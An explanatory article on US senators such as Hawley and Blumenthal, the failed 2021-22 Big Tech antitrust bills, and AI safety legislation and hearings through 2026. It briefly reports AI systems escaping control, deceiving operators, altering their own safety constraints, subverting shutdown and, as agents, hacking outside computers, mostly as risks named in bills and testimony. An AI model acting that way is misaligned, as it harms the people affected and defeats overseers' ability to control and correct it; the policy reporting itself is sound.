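# Populist senators, antimonopoly politics and AI safety bills in the US Congress

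## The senators, the two agendas and how a Senate bill passes or dies

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require companies to take part in a federal testing program at the Department of Energy before releasing an advanced AI model in the United States. The department would collect data on how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Much of the bill's list of such incidents covers disasters that AI safety researchers worry about, such as a system escaping human control, deceiving its operators or being turned into a weapon by a hostile state. The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

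Harm to competition is an odd thing to test an AI model for. It is normally a matter for antitrust law, which targets monopolies and the abuse of market power by regulating companies' conduct and mergers. The entry is probably there because both senators had spent years attacking the largest technology companies, or "Big Tech", before they wrote an AI bill together.

Since 2023 they and a few colleagues have written bills to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), make its developers pay for the harm it causes, and put them under federal oversight. Little of this has become law. The Republican-led Congress of 2025 and 2026 largely promoted AI development and declined to restrict it, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

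### The senators

Hawley, who was Missouri's attorney general before he entered the Senate in 2019, is the most active Republican in the group. His support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes. Most Republicans on his subcommittee respond that the US needs to stay ahead of China. Blumenthal, Hawley's regular partner on AI since 2023, was Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years. In that job he sued tobacco companies and joined the states' antitrust case against Microsoft.

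Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota is the Democrat most closely tied to antitrust legislation. She and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsor the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop dominant online platforms from favoring their own products. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, a former bankruptcy law professor, proposed breaking up Amazon, Google and Facebook in 2019, when she was running for president.

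Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, goes furthest on AI itself. He wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly everything, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centers while Congress writes AI rules. Hawley called for his own data center moratorium that November, the first Republican senator to do so, according to a Washington Examiner story on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page.

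Chris Murphy, Connecticut's other Democratic senator, has urged his party since its 2024 defeat to campaign against concentrated corporate power. He and Hawley announced an AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026, according to the press notices on Votewiser's *Josh Hawley MO Republican Senator*. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, joined Hawley in 2025 on a bill to apply product liability law to AI. Durbin chose not to run again in 2026. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, came to the subject through children's online safety and musicians' rights. She and Blumenthal wrote the Kids Online Safety Act.

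Ted Cruz of Texas is their chief opponent. He favors light federal rules, but his position as chair of the Commerce Committee matters more than his views. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *GOP 2028 Hopefuls Clash Over Party’s Economic Direction* (2026), names Cruz and Hawley as likely presidential candidates who are pushing their party toward different economic policies.

Journalists call several of these senators populists, roughly meaning politicians who set ordinary people against powerful companies. Sanders and Warren have had that label for years. Politico wrote of Hawley's "populist push" against AI, a phrase that Raw Story repeated in *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Hawley's own rhetoric fits the label. In a June 2026 op-ed, which the blog Tony's Kansas City excerpted in *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026), he refused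 to leave decisions about AI to "the venture capitalists and the engineers in Palo Alto".

The left has met Hawley's turn against corporations with both welcome and alarm. *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)* (Kuttner, 2026) quotes the head of a progressive think tank who found his anger at corporations authentic and feared that he would outflank the Democrats. Democratic strategists who spoke to Winsor (2026) for *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* saw the backlash against Big Tech as their party's chance to take back "the populist mantle" and complained that its leaders were slow to use it.

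The word "populist" fits Blumenthal poorly. He argues like the state attorney general he used to be, saying that when a company sells something dangerous, a competent public office ought to inspect it. When he and Hawley launched their testing bill, he promised in a statement quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* that "a federal entity is on the lookout". That promise relies on expert regulators, whom populists tend to distrust. He and Hawley can want the same bill without agreeing on who the enemy is.

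### Antimonopoly politics and AI safety

In 2026 Hawley chaired two hearings with very different witnesses. The August 4 hearing was about surveillance pricing, in which sellers use AI and personal data to charge each customer as much as that customer will probably pay. According to Kuttner, the witnesses included the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for tougher antitrust enforcement. The September 30 hearing was about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked into outside computer systems. Hawley heard from the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and from Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

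Antimonopoly politics is the view that concentrated private economic power is a political danger, and that government should break it up or regulate it tightly. Its supporters object to high prices, but they also fear that a company that controls what people buy, read or earn will end up governing them without being elected.

The AI safety agenda focuses on the dangers of the technology itself. Its supporters fear catastrophic accidents, misuse by criminals or hostile states (for example, to launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon), and loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction. The Senate bill's legal definition of loss of control covers a system that changes its own safety constraints without authorization or subverts attempts to shut it down.

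An antimonopolist can object to one company controlling everybody's access to a model even if the model is perfectly reliable, while a safety researcher can object to a dangerous model however many companies compete to sell it. Both agree that the companies should not be left to judge themselves. Hawley and Blumenthal expressed this shared view when they wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," in a letter that Solender (2026) obtained for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

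The two agendas can also conflict. Testing and reporting cost money, and a trillion-dollar company can absorb a cost that might put a small rival out of business. The risk to small companies is greater with licensing, which requires a company to get government permission before it builds or releases a product. Many safety researchers would like competing developers to share information about dangers, or even to slow down together, but agreements among competitors can raise antitrust concerns. If antimonopolists succeed in increasing the number of frontier developers, a safety regulator will have more of them to watch. How serious these conflicts are depends on how a particular bill is drafted.

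### Section 230, product liability and preemption

Most of the bills rely on one or more of three pieces of existing law.

Section 230, enacted in 1996, shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. Lawyers can argue over whether the shield covers chatbots, because the company's own model composes the answer, but it does so in reply to a user's prompt and after training on text that other people wrote.

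Product liability law, which is mostly state law, makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. An injured person who sues for negligence has to prove that the maker was careless, while strict liability requires proof only of the defect and the harm. Courts have often treated software as a service rather than a product, so product liability law has long been hard to apply to it. This is why Hawley insisted at his September 2026 hearing that AI agents are "a product" whose makers should answer for the damage. Roll Call reported that the bill he was then planning would have made developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified that day, recommended strict liability for developers, which would put a much heavier burden on the companies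 than Hawley's plan.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject or from going beyond the federal rule. A draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September 2026 would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Such an offer is a difficult trade for senators who want tough rules. Because so much liability law is state law, a broadly worded preemption clause could remove more safeguards than the rest of the bill adds.

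### From introduction to a vote

Any senator can introduce a bill, so introduction alone means little. The Senate then refers the bill to a committee, almost always the single one responsible for its main subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and the chair decides which get attention, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. The chair may call a hearing, but the markup matters more, because that is where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The chair also chooses the text for the markup and may use a new draft instead of the bill a colleague introduced.

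The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which Cruz chairs. Under the Senate's rules, the committee's subjects include interstate commerce, communications and technology policy. Neither sponsor sits on Commerce. Their influence is on Judiciary, which handles antitrust and the courts, and on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Hawley chairs a subcommittee of each, which lets him call witnesses and attract press coverage, but only a full committee can send a bill to the Senate floor. Sponsors can influence a little which committee receives a bill by how they draft it, since a bill about lawsuits will tend to go to Judiciary. A bill about testing commercial technology before its release is much harder to steer away from Commerce.

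Cruz, meanwhile, was negotiating a different AI safety bill with Klobuchar. By late September 2026 their talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the period between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, when members who lost or are retiring still vote.

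A bill can reach the floor without a committee's approval, though this is less common, and that is presumably why Hawley and Blumenthal addressed their September letter to the leadership. On the floor, opponents can filibuster. A simple majority cannot end debate on most bills, so opponents can prevent a vote by threatening to talk indefinitely. To stop them, at least 16 senators sign a cloture motion. The Senate votes on it after two days of session, and it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the vote on final passage, which requires only a simple majority. Opponents can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill, so a minority can force the sponsors to find 60 votes twice. This process takes up floor time, and a majority leader may refuse to set aside that time even for a bill that would pass.

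As a shortcut, a senator can ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill at once, which succeeds only if nobody objects. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, around October 1, 2026, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate and went to the House (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*).

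Sponsors can also attach their proposal to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization or a measure to fund the government. This is easier in the Senate than in the House because most Senate amendments need not concern the same subject as the bill. After the Senate votes for cloture, however, it allows only amendments that are on the subject and were submitted in advance. A sponsor therefore does best to get the language into the text that party leaders negotiate beforehand. Opponents of AI regulation can also use must-pass bills, for instance by adding a preemption clause.

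The House must pass a Senate bill in identical form, and the president can then veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but it rarely does. In 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, and President Trump repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules.

Most bills that survive the earlier steps die because time runs out. A bill stays pending until it passes or the two-year Congress adjourns for good, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History*. The current Congress, the 119th, convened on January 3, 2025. If the testing bill has not passed by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start from referral.

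They would do so in a Senate controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, as Giella (2026) notes in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat. Even if all 56 voted together, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Kight (2026), in *Senate Dems can look forward to unlikely MAGA allies*, suggests that votes could come from a small bloc of Republicans, including Hawley, who also want to take on corporate power. The majority party chairs every committee, so Cruz will no longer decide which bills Commerce marks up.

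## 2017 to 2022: the antitrust campaign against large technology companies

Hawley and Blumenthal each challenged a dominant software company as a state attorney general, almost twenty years apart and for different reasons. By late 2021 they were sponsoring the same two antitrust bills. Both bills cleared the Judiciary Committee comfortably but died without a vote of the full Senate. The two senators had already said about Google, Apple and Facebook much of what they later said about AI companies.

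### Two attorneys general

On November 13, 2017, Hawley subpoenaed Google. He was investigating whether the company had broken Missouri's consumer-protection and antitrust laws in how it collected data on users, took content from other websites and ranked its own services in search results, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google Faces Regulatory Fire in U.S.* (2017). "I will not let Missouri consumers and businesses be exploited by industry giants," he said in a statement quoted in Competition Policy International's *Missouri AG subpoenas Google in antitrust investigation*.

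Hawley was already running for the Senate when, as Missouri attorney general, he began investigating Google. When reporters asked whether the campaign had influenced him, he said the goal was to "protect the people of Missouri" (Southeast Missourian, *Missouri attorney general investigating Google*). Manne (2017) called the investigation political opportunism in *An ambitious AG, a disgruntled competitor, and the contrived antitrust case*. The timing gives that charge some weight, though Hawley kept up his attacks long after winning his seat.

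Hawley left for Washington in January 2019 without having sued Google. His successor, Schmitt (2020), announced in *Missouri Attorney General Joins Department of Justice Lawsuit Against Google* that Missouri had joined the department and ten other states in accusing the company of illegally maintaining monopolies in search and search advertising. That case depended mostly on the deals that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. Hawley's subpoena was not about those deals, so the case does little to settle whether his investigation had merit.

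In April 2021 Hawley introduced two antitrust bills. One, the Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act, would have banned all mergers and acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion. Under this ban, Google could not have bought the navigation app Waze, according to the Benton Institute's *Senator Hawley Introduces The 'Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act'*. Courts in antitrust cases usually ask whether a company's conduct has hurt consumers, most often through higher prices. Hawley wanted them to ask instead whether it had hurt competition, which is easier to prove. A company that lost a federal antitrust case would have forfeited its profits from the monopolistic conduct.

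Axios' *Hawley unveils "trust-busting" plan* (2021) remarked that the plan would fit on Warren's or Sanders's agenda. *Senator Josh Hawley Joins Growing Number in Congress*, by the corporate law firm White & Case, likewise likened the bill to proposals by Klobuchar and Lina Khan, then a nominee to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A week later, Hawley introduced the Bust Up Big Tech Act (Amato 2021, *Senator Hawley's Antitrust Bills Take Aim At Mega-Corporations*), which would have stopped companies like Amazon from selling their own goods on the marketplaces they run.

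Hawley's book, *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, came out that May. Simon & Schuster had dropped it after the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and the conservative publisher Regnery took it on. In the book, Hawley likens the technology companies to the railroad and oil barons of the late nineteenth century, presents Theodore Roosevelt as the model for dealing with them, and argues that ordinary people cannot govern themselves when a few corporations run the economy. This is fairly pure antimonopoly politics, but it gives prominence to a conservative grievance about control of speech. Hawley listed speech first when his office announced his merger bill: "These monopoly powers control our speech, our economy, our country."

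Blumenthal began with a more conventional antitrust case. As Connecticut's attorney general, he joined the Justice Department and nineteen other states in suing Microsoft in May 1998. They accused the company of using its Windows monopoly to crush a rival web browser, Netscape, partly by building its own browser into Windows. A trial judge ordered the company's breakup in 2000. An appeals court overturned the order the next year but agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. The Justice Department then settled for limits on Microsoft's conduct. Blumenthal and eight other state attorneys general rejected the settlement and asked the court for tougher terms, mostly without success.

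The Microsoft case was about a company that used its platform to favor its own product over a competitor's. Blumenthal's later work on app stores addressed the same problem, and it seems likely that the case led to that work. His work on children's safety grew out of consumer protection. In 2021 he and Blackburn led five hearings on social media companies, the last with Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Their Kids Online Safety Act, which followed in 2022, would have given platforms a legal duty to prevent and reduce harm to minors and required them to give minors the strictest privacy settings by default.

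### What the two bills would have forbidden

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act came out of a House subcommittee's 16-month investigation of Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple, which ended in October 2020 with a 450-page report. Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill a year later. It had six original sponsors from each party, including Grassley, Hawley, Blumenthal and Durbin (U.S. Congress, 2021).

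The main target of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act was self-preferencing, the antitrust term for a platform's favoring of its own products. For example, Google shows Google Maps content with its search results. A competing map service needs Google Search to find users, and Google decides how prominently that service appears. A Congressional Research Service study, *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (Sykes 2022), lists Google's display of Maps content among the practices the bill might have outlawed. It also lists Amazon's preference for itself in the "Buy Box", the button that determines which seller gets the sale when a customer clicks. In either case, the government would have had to show that the preference would "materially harm competition", a phrase with no settled meaning in antitrust law.

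Klobuchar's revised draft of May 2022 covered online platforms that met three conditions. The platform needed at least 50 million monthly users in the United States, or 100,000 business users. Its owner needed $550 billion in annual sales or market value, or a billion users worldwide. The platform also had to be one that other businesses could not easily do without. The draft banned ten kinds of conduct. It required the government to prove harm to competition for three of them, including self-preferencing. For the other seven, such as blocking rivals' access to features that the platform's own products use, the company had to prove that there was no harm. Fines could reach 10 percent of US revenue.

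The Open App Markets Act, which Blumenthal, Blackburn and Klobuchar introduced in August 2021, was narrower. It applied to any company whose app store had more than 50 million US users, which in practice meant Apple and Google. U.S. Congress' *Open App Markets Act* (2022) lists eleven sponsors, five Democrats and six Republicans, with Hawley again among them. One sponsor gave the standard example in a floor speech in the Congressional Record (2022), saying that Apple forces developers to use its own expensive payment system. The bill would have let the maker of a game bill players directly and tell them about a lower price elsewhere. It would also have let users install apps without using the official store.

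Apple and Google said that controlling their stores kept phones secure. The bill exempted measures necessary for privacy or security if the company could prove that they were narrow and not a pretext for shutting out competitors. The original text required "clear and convincing evidence". In a concession to the companies, the committee lowered the standard to a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. The bill would also have let developers sue for three times their losses.

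In January 2022 the Judiciary Committee approved the first bill by 16 votes to 6, according to *Klobuchar, Grassley Statements on Judiciary Committee Passage of First Major Technology Bill*, from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. It approved the app store bill on February 3. The vote was 21 to 1 according to the American Principles Project's *Senate Committee Votes to Advance Big Tech Antitrust Bill* (2022), but 20 to 2 in most press reports at the time. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who offered several amendments, warned his colleagues that "we can't let our bloodlust for big tech blind us" to flaws in the text, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves Open App Markets Act Forward* (2022).

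### Censorship, market power and breakups

Some of the senators who voted for these bills wanted different things from them. In a July 2022 speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022), Klobuchar complained that "a few Big Tech titans" had become the largest corporations the country had ever seen. Many conservatives cared more about what those corporations removed from their platforms. The American Principles Project, a conservative group, backed the app store bill partly because Apple and Google had removed Parler, a social network popular on the right, from their app stores.

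The disagreement was sharpest over a clause of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act that would have barred a large platform from applying its terms of service unequally to similar business users, if doing so harmed competition. Cruz told the committee that he supported the act because it would help with "the problem of censorship". Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, feared that the same restriction would hamper efforts against hate speech and misinformation. In the House committee, a Democrat proposed an amendment to protect content moderation explicitly. The bill's Democratic sponsor, David Cicilline, voted against the amendment because he thought the bill wouldn't affect moderation, and Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, did so because he thought platforms would use the protection to discriminate against conservatives.

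Several of the commentators that Sykes cites thought courts were unlikely to treat removing a post as harm to competition. If they were right, Cruz was supporting the bill for something it would not have done. The vagueness probably helped attract votes in committee, but it caused problems later. In June 2022, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and other Democratic senators asked Klobuchar to fix the moderation problem. An industry group's television ads that December appealed to a similar fear, claiming that the app store bill would "force companies to provide a soapbox to dangerous extremists", as The Hill's *Big Tech bills left out of sweeping government spending bill* reported.

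Section 230, which shields platforms from legal liability, divided the two sides in the same way. Both could vote to repeal it, but the result could have pleased only one of them. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to Hawley's technology agenda, pointed out that progressives wanted repeal so that platforms would moderate more, while Republicans wanted to punish platforms for moderating too much.

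The parties divided less neatly over breakups. Hawley and Warren both wanted to split the companies up, while Klobuchar and Blumenthal focused on bills that regulated the companies' conduct without breaking them up. Breakups obviously appeal to people who distrust regulators, because a rule about fair treatment needs an agency to interpret and enforce it year after year. But Hawley also sponsored both of the milder bills, so he had already accepted supervision as a remedy before he turned to AI.

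### Why neither bill got a floor vote

Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, decided which bills reached the Senate floor. He had been promising colleagues a vote since May 2022, according to TIME's *Schumer Kills Bills Big Tech Feared Most* (2022). In July he said he would hold one if the self-preferencing bill had 60 supporters, but a Washington Post count found fewer, as Axios' *Congress' push to regulate Big Tech is fizzling out* (2022) reported. In August he told donors that the votes weren't there, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2022) relayed.

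The sponsors disagreed with Schumer's count. Grassley said he had more than 20 Republicans. The Democratic caucus had 50 senators, so if Grassley was right, the bill could have lost ten Democrats and still had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Nobody outside the leadership can check either count. Senators often promise to support a bill that they expect never to reach the floor, and a leader who would rather avoid a vote has reason to count cautiously.

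Time was also short. Klobuchar said the Senate missed the summer vote because Democrats gave priority to the Inflation Reduction Act, their large climate, health and tax bill (The Washington Times, 2022). Lobbying added to the pressure. Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021, according to a separate Fortune story (2022). The American Prospect (2023), a progressive magazine that sided with the antitrust campaigners, put industry lobbying at $277 million, apparently using a broader count. Congressional sources told TIME that the companies' advertising had frightened some Democrats who faced reelection that year. Speaker Nancy Pelosi did not want House members to take a hard vote before the Senate had acted.

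After the November election, the sponsors' last chance to pass the two antitrust bills was the $1.7 trillion year-end spending bill. Schumer told Democrats that the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, objected to including them. Republican staffers told TIME that McConnell was telling his own senators the opposite. The spending bill left out both antitrust bills and the Kids Online Safety Act. It did give the antitrust campaigners $85 million more for the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division, higher fees for companies seeking approval of large mergers, and a rule to keep states' antitrust suits in the courts the states had chosen.

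Hawley blamed campaign money, telling TIME that "Chuck Schumer is not a man of his word" and that Big Tech had donated millions to Democrats in 2020 and "got what they paid for". Schumer replied that he supported the bills and would keep working on them. The industry campaign Don't Break What Works (2022) said the sponsors never had 60 votes because the bill would have raised prices and weakened phone security. The donations don't prove Hawley's charge, since Schumer could have been reluctant, as leaders ordinarily are, to use scarce days on a bill that split his own party. Either way, the companies got what they wanted, and no senator had to vote against the bills on the floor.

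Republicans took control of the House in January 2023. Their new Judiciary chair, Jim Jordan, cared about alleged censorship of conservatives and had little interest in antitrust bills, so the House continued to pursue the right's complaint about the technology companies but dropped the left's. The sponsors reintroduced the app store bill in 2025 and the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in June 2026.

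### From platforms to AI

The senators involved were the first link between the antitrust campaign and AI legislation. Seven senators attended a September 2023 hearing on AI legislation, according to the record in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Six of them (Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar, Blackburn, Mazie Hirono of Hawaii and John Kennedy of Louisiana) had sponsored the Open App Markets Act. The overlap is partly a coincidence of committee assignments, since all six sat on Judiciary. Committee assignments probably also explain why Blumenthal worked with Hawley on AI, although he had worked with Blackburn on children's safety. In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee on privacy and technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

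The habit of working in bipartisan pairs was more deliberate. In an interview before his and Hawley's first AI hearing, in May 2023, Blumenthal said he expected cooperation on AI "just as we've done on social media", and cited his bill with Blackburn as the example (Spokane Public Radio, *Congress is holding hearings on how to regulate emerging AI technology*, 2023). He and Hawley also favored enforcement by the states. Both antitrust bills would have let state attorneys general sue, and at the September hearing Blumenthal said that he and Hawley, as former state attorneys general, had "a deep and abiding affection" for the office's powers.

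Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that technology companies cannot police themselves before they took an interest in AI. "Self-policing depends on trust. The trust is gone," Blumenthal said at the Instagram hearing, according to his office. Years later, Hawley made a similar argument about companies whose chatbots had harmed children, saying that they "cannot be trusted with this power", according to his office's *ICYMI*. Hawley's statement appears to descend from Blumenthal's, though this is an inference. Blumenthal did not immediately apply the argument to AI developers. At the May 2023 hearing, he still hoped for voluntary action and told the industry that it didn't "have to wait for Congress".

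Both senators explicitly cited social media as a precedent. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Blumenthal said that day, in the transcript published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Hawley told the September hearing that Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world" and called the result "nearly an unmitigated disaster".

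The senators were describing two different mistakes. Congress waited while the platforms grew too big to control, and it passed Section 230. The first mistake suggests that government should inspect AI systems before they cause harm, and the second that it should let injured people sue. Blumenthal named both mistakes in his opening statement in May 2023, and the senators have pursued both remedies in their AI bills ever since. The precedent is a decent argument for acting early, but a much weaker guide to what the rules should be, since harm to teenagers on Instagram has little in common with the danger of a model helping someone build a weapon.

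Hawley also brought his older complaints about large technology companies into the AI debate. At a July 2023 hearing, he questioned AI leaders about Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). That December, while arguing for a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, he complained that the social media companies "censor the living daylights out of anybody they don't like" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023).

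What the senators learned from losing is less clear. The antitrust bills had sponsors from both parties and passed committee by wide margins, but one man was able to stop them because he controlled the schedule. Blumenthal still seemed to believe in coalition-building in September 2023, when he thanked Schumer for his support and said that more hearings would win over more colleagues. Three months later, Hawley instead asked for unanimous consent to pass the Section 230 bill, and Cruz objected. Hawley may have drawn a lesson from 2022, since an opponent has to object in public to block such a request, and nobody had to do that to kill the antitrust bills.

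## 2023 and 2024: hearings, a licensing framework and the first liability bill

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about three weeks before congressional leaders left both antitrust bills out of the year-end spending bill. On May 16, 2023, Blumenthal opened his subcommittee's first hearing on AI by playing a recording of a speech that ChatGPT had written. Voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had read it aloud in his voice.

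Blumenthal and Hawley held two more hearings that year, in July and September, and they wanted the series to lead to legislation. In June they introduced a short liability bill, and in September they published a plan for licensing AI developers. Congress enacted neither, though their 2025 testing bill included part of the plan.

### May 2023: Altman asks for a license

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for regulation at the May hearing. When Kennedy demanded specific rules, Altman listed three, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. The government would set safety tests that a model had to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would check the results, so that nobody had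 to rely on the company or the agency alone.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the line should fall. Altman said the easiest method was a compute threshold, so that the law would apply to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. That number would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, such as help create a new biological agent or manipulate people's beliefs. A regulator can count computing operations before a model exists, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. Testing for the dangerous abilities themselves would address the regulator's actual concern, but someone has to build the model first.

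Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychology professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry's claims, proposed regulation modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before releasing a system to 100 million people, a company would have to show outside scientists that the benefits exceeded the harms. An agency would monitor the system after release and could recall it. He cited Auto-GPT as an example of what worried him. It was an open-source program that let a language model write code and act on the internet, and independent programmers had built it within weeks of OpenAI releasing plug-ins for ChatGPT.

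The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI in particular areas, such as elections or hiring, rather than the underlying technology. She saw no need for a new agency because existing regulators already oversaw many of these uses. IBM sold AI mainly to other businesses, so rules on uses would probably have fallen heavily on its customers. Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the full committee, was incredulous. He argued that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and he wanted an agency that could put an AI company out of business by revoking its license. Under friendlier questioning from Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, Montgomery accepted that a specialized regulator might eventually have a role.

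A conservative Republican and the head of the leading AI company both supported a federal licensing agency, while IBM resisted the idea. Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. Hawley objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked why Congress didn't simply let people sue.

### July 2023: dangerous models and their owners

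By the second hearing, on July 25, Blumenthal had decided that the country needed some kind of AI regulator. He wanted it to fund research on defenses as well as write rules. His witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

Amodei's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee concentrated on biological weapons. Some steps in making them require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, which protects the public from many would-be attackers. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply this knowledge. Amodei said current models could fill in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from their progress, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing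 steps within two or three years.

Amodei asked for a set of tests that every new model must pass before release, including tests by outside parties and government security experts. He also wanted money for the science of testing, because a regulator without reliable tests would end up approving models automatically. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency did the work. Both he and Altman supported regulation, but their proposals were quite different, since a government can require tests without giving an official general discretion over who may build AI. The testing bill of 2025 was closer to Amodei's proposal.

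Bengio supported licenses and thought the right regulation could cut the probability of a "rogue AI" by perhaps a factor of 100, though this was his own calculation and he didn't show how he had reached it. Because no regulation would be perfect, he also wanted nonprofit laboratories to work with allied governments to develop defenses against systems that escaped control.

Russell's main idea was compulsory recall. If a system broke into other computers, defamed real people or helped terrorists build a weapon, the government would order it off the market until the developer could show that it would never do so again. By the figures he had seen, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into startups pursuing human-level AI, and no public agency could match that. He preferred recall because the threat of losing a product would force its developer to spend some of its own money on understanding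 it.

Hawley spent much of his time asking who owned these companies. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent, and that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was close to 49 percent. Amodei said the first report was broadly correct and that Google controlled no board seats. Hawley asked whether Google would build Anthropic's model, Claude, into its search engine, where it could learn exactly what held each user's attention. Amodei said this wasn't happening at the time and described how Anthropic trained Claude to follow written principles, including one against misinformation. Hawley then asked whether the company also told Claude "not to help massive companies make a profit".

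Amodei had answered about the model's behavior, which he had some power to change, but Hawley was worried that even a perfectly well-behaved model might enrich Google at its users' expense. The witnesses had described engineered pandemics that afternoon, but Hawley called a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI "the true nightmare". He also brought up the pay of workers in Kenya, who had averaged between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. Blumenthal asked more about safety, and all three witnesses nodded when he asked whether companies should have to report dangerous failures as airlines do.

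### The Bipartisan Framework

In early September, a few days before the third hearing, the senators published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an outline with no legislative text. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and new technology, lists the framework's five parts, beginning with a licensing system under an independent oversight body.

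Two kinds of model would have needed a license. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes the description of the first kind as "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)". The second kind was models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. This combined Altman's approach, based on a model's power, with Montgomery's, based on its use. To keep a license, a developer would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents. Crowell's *Oversight of AI* explains that the oversight body could audit applicants. The body would also have worked with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general.

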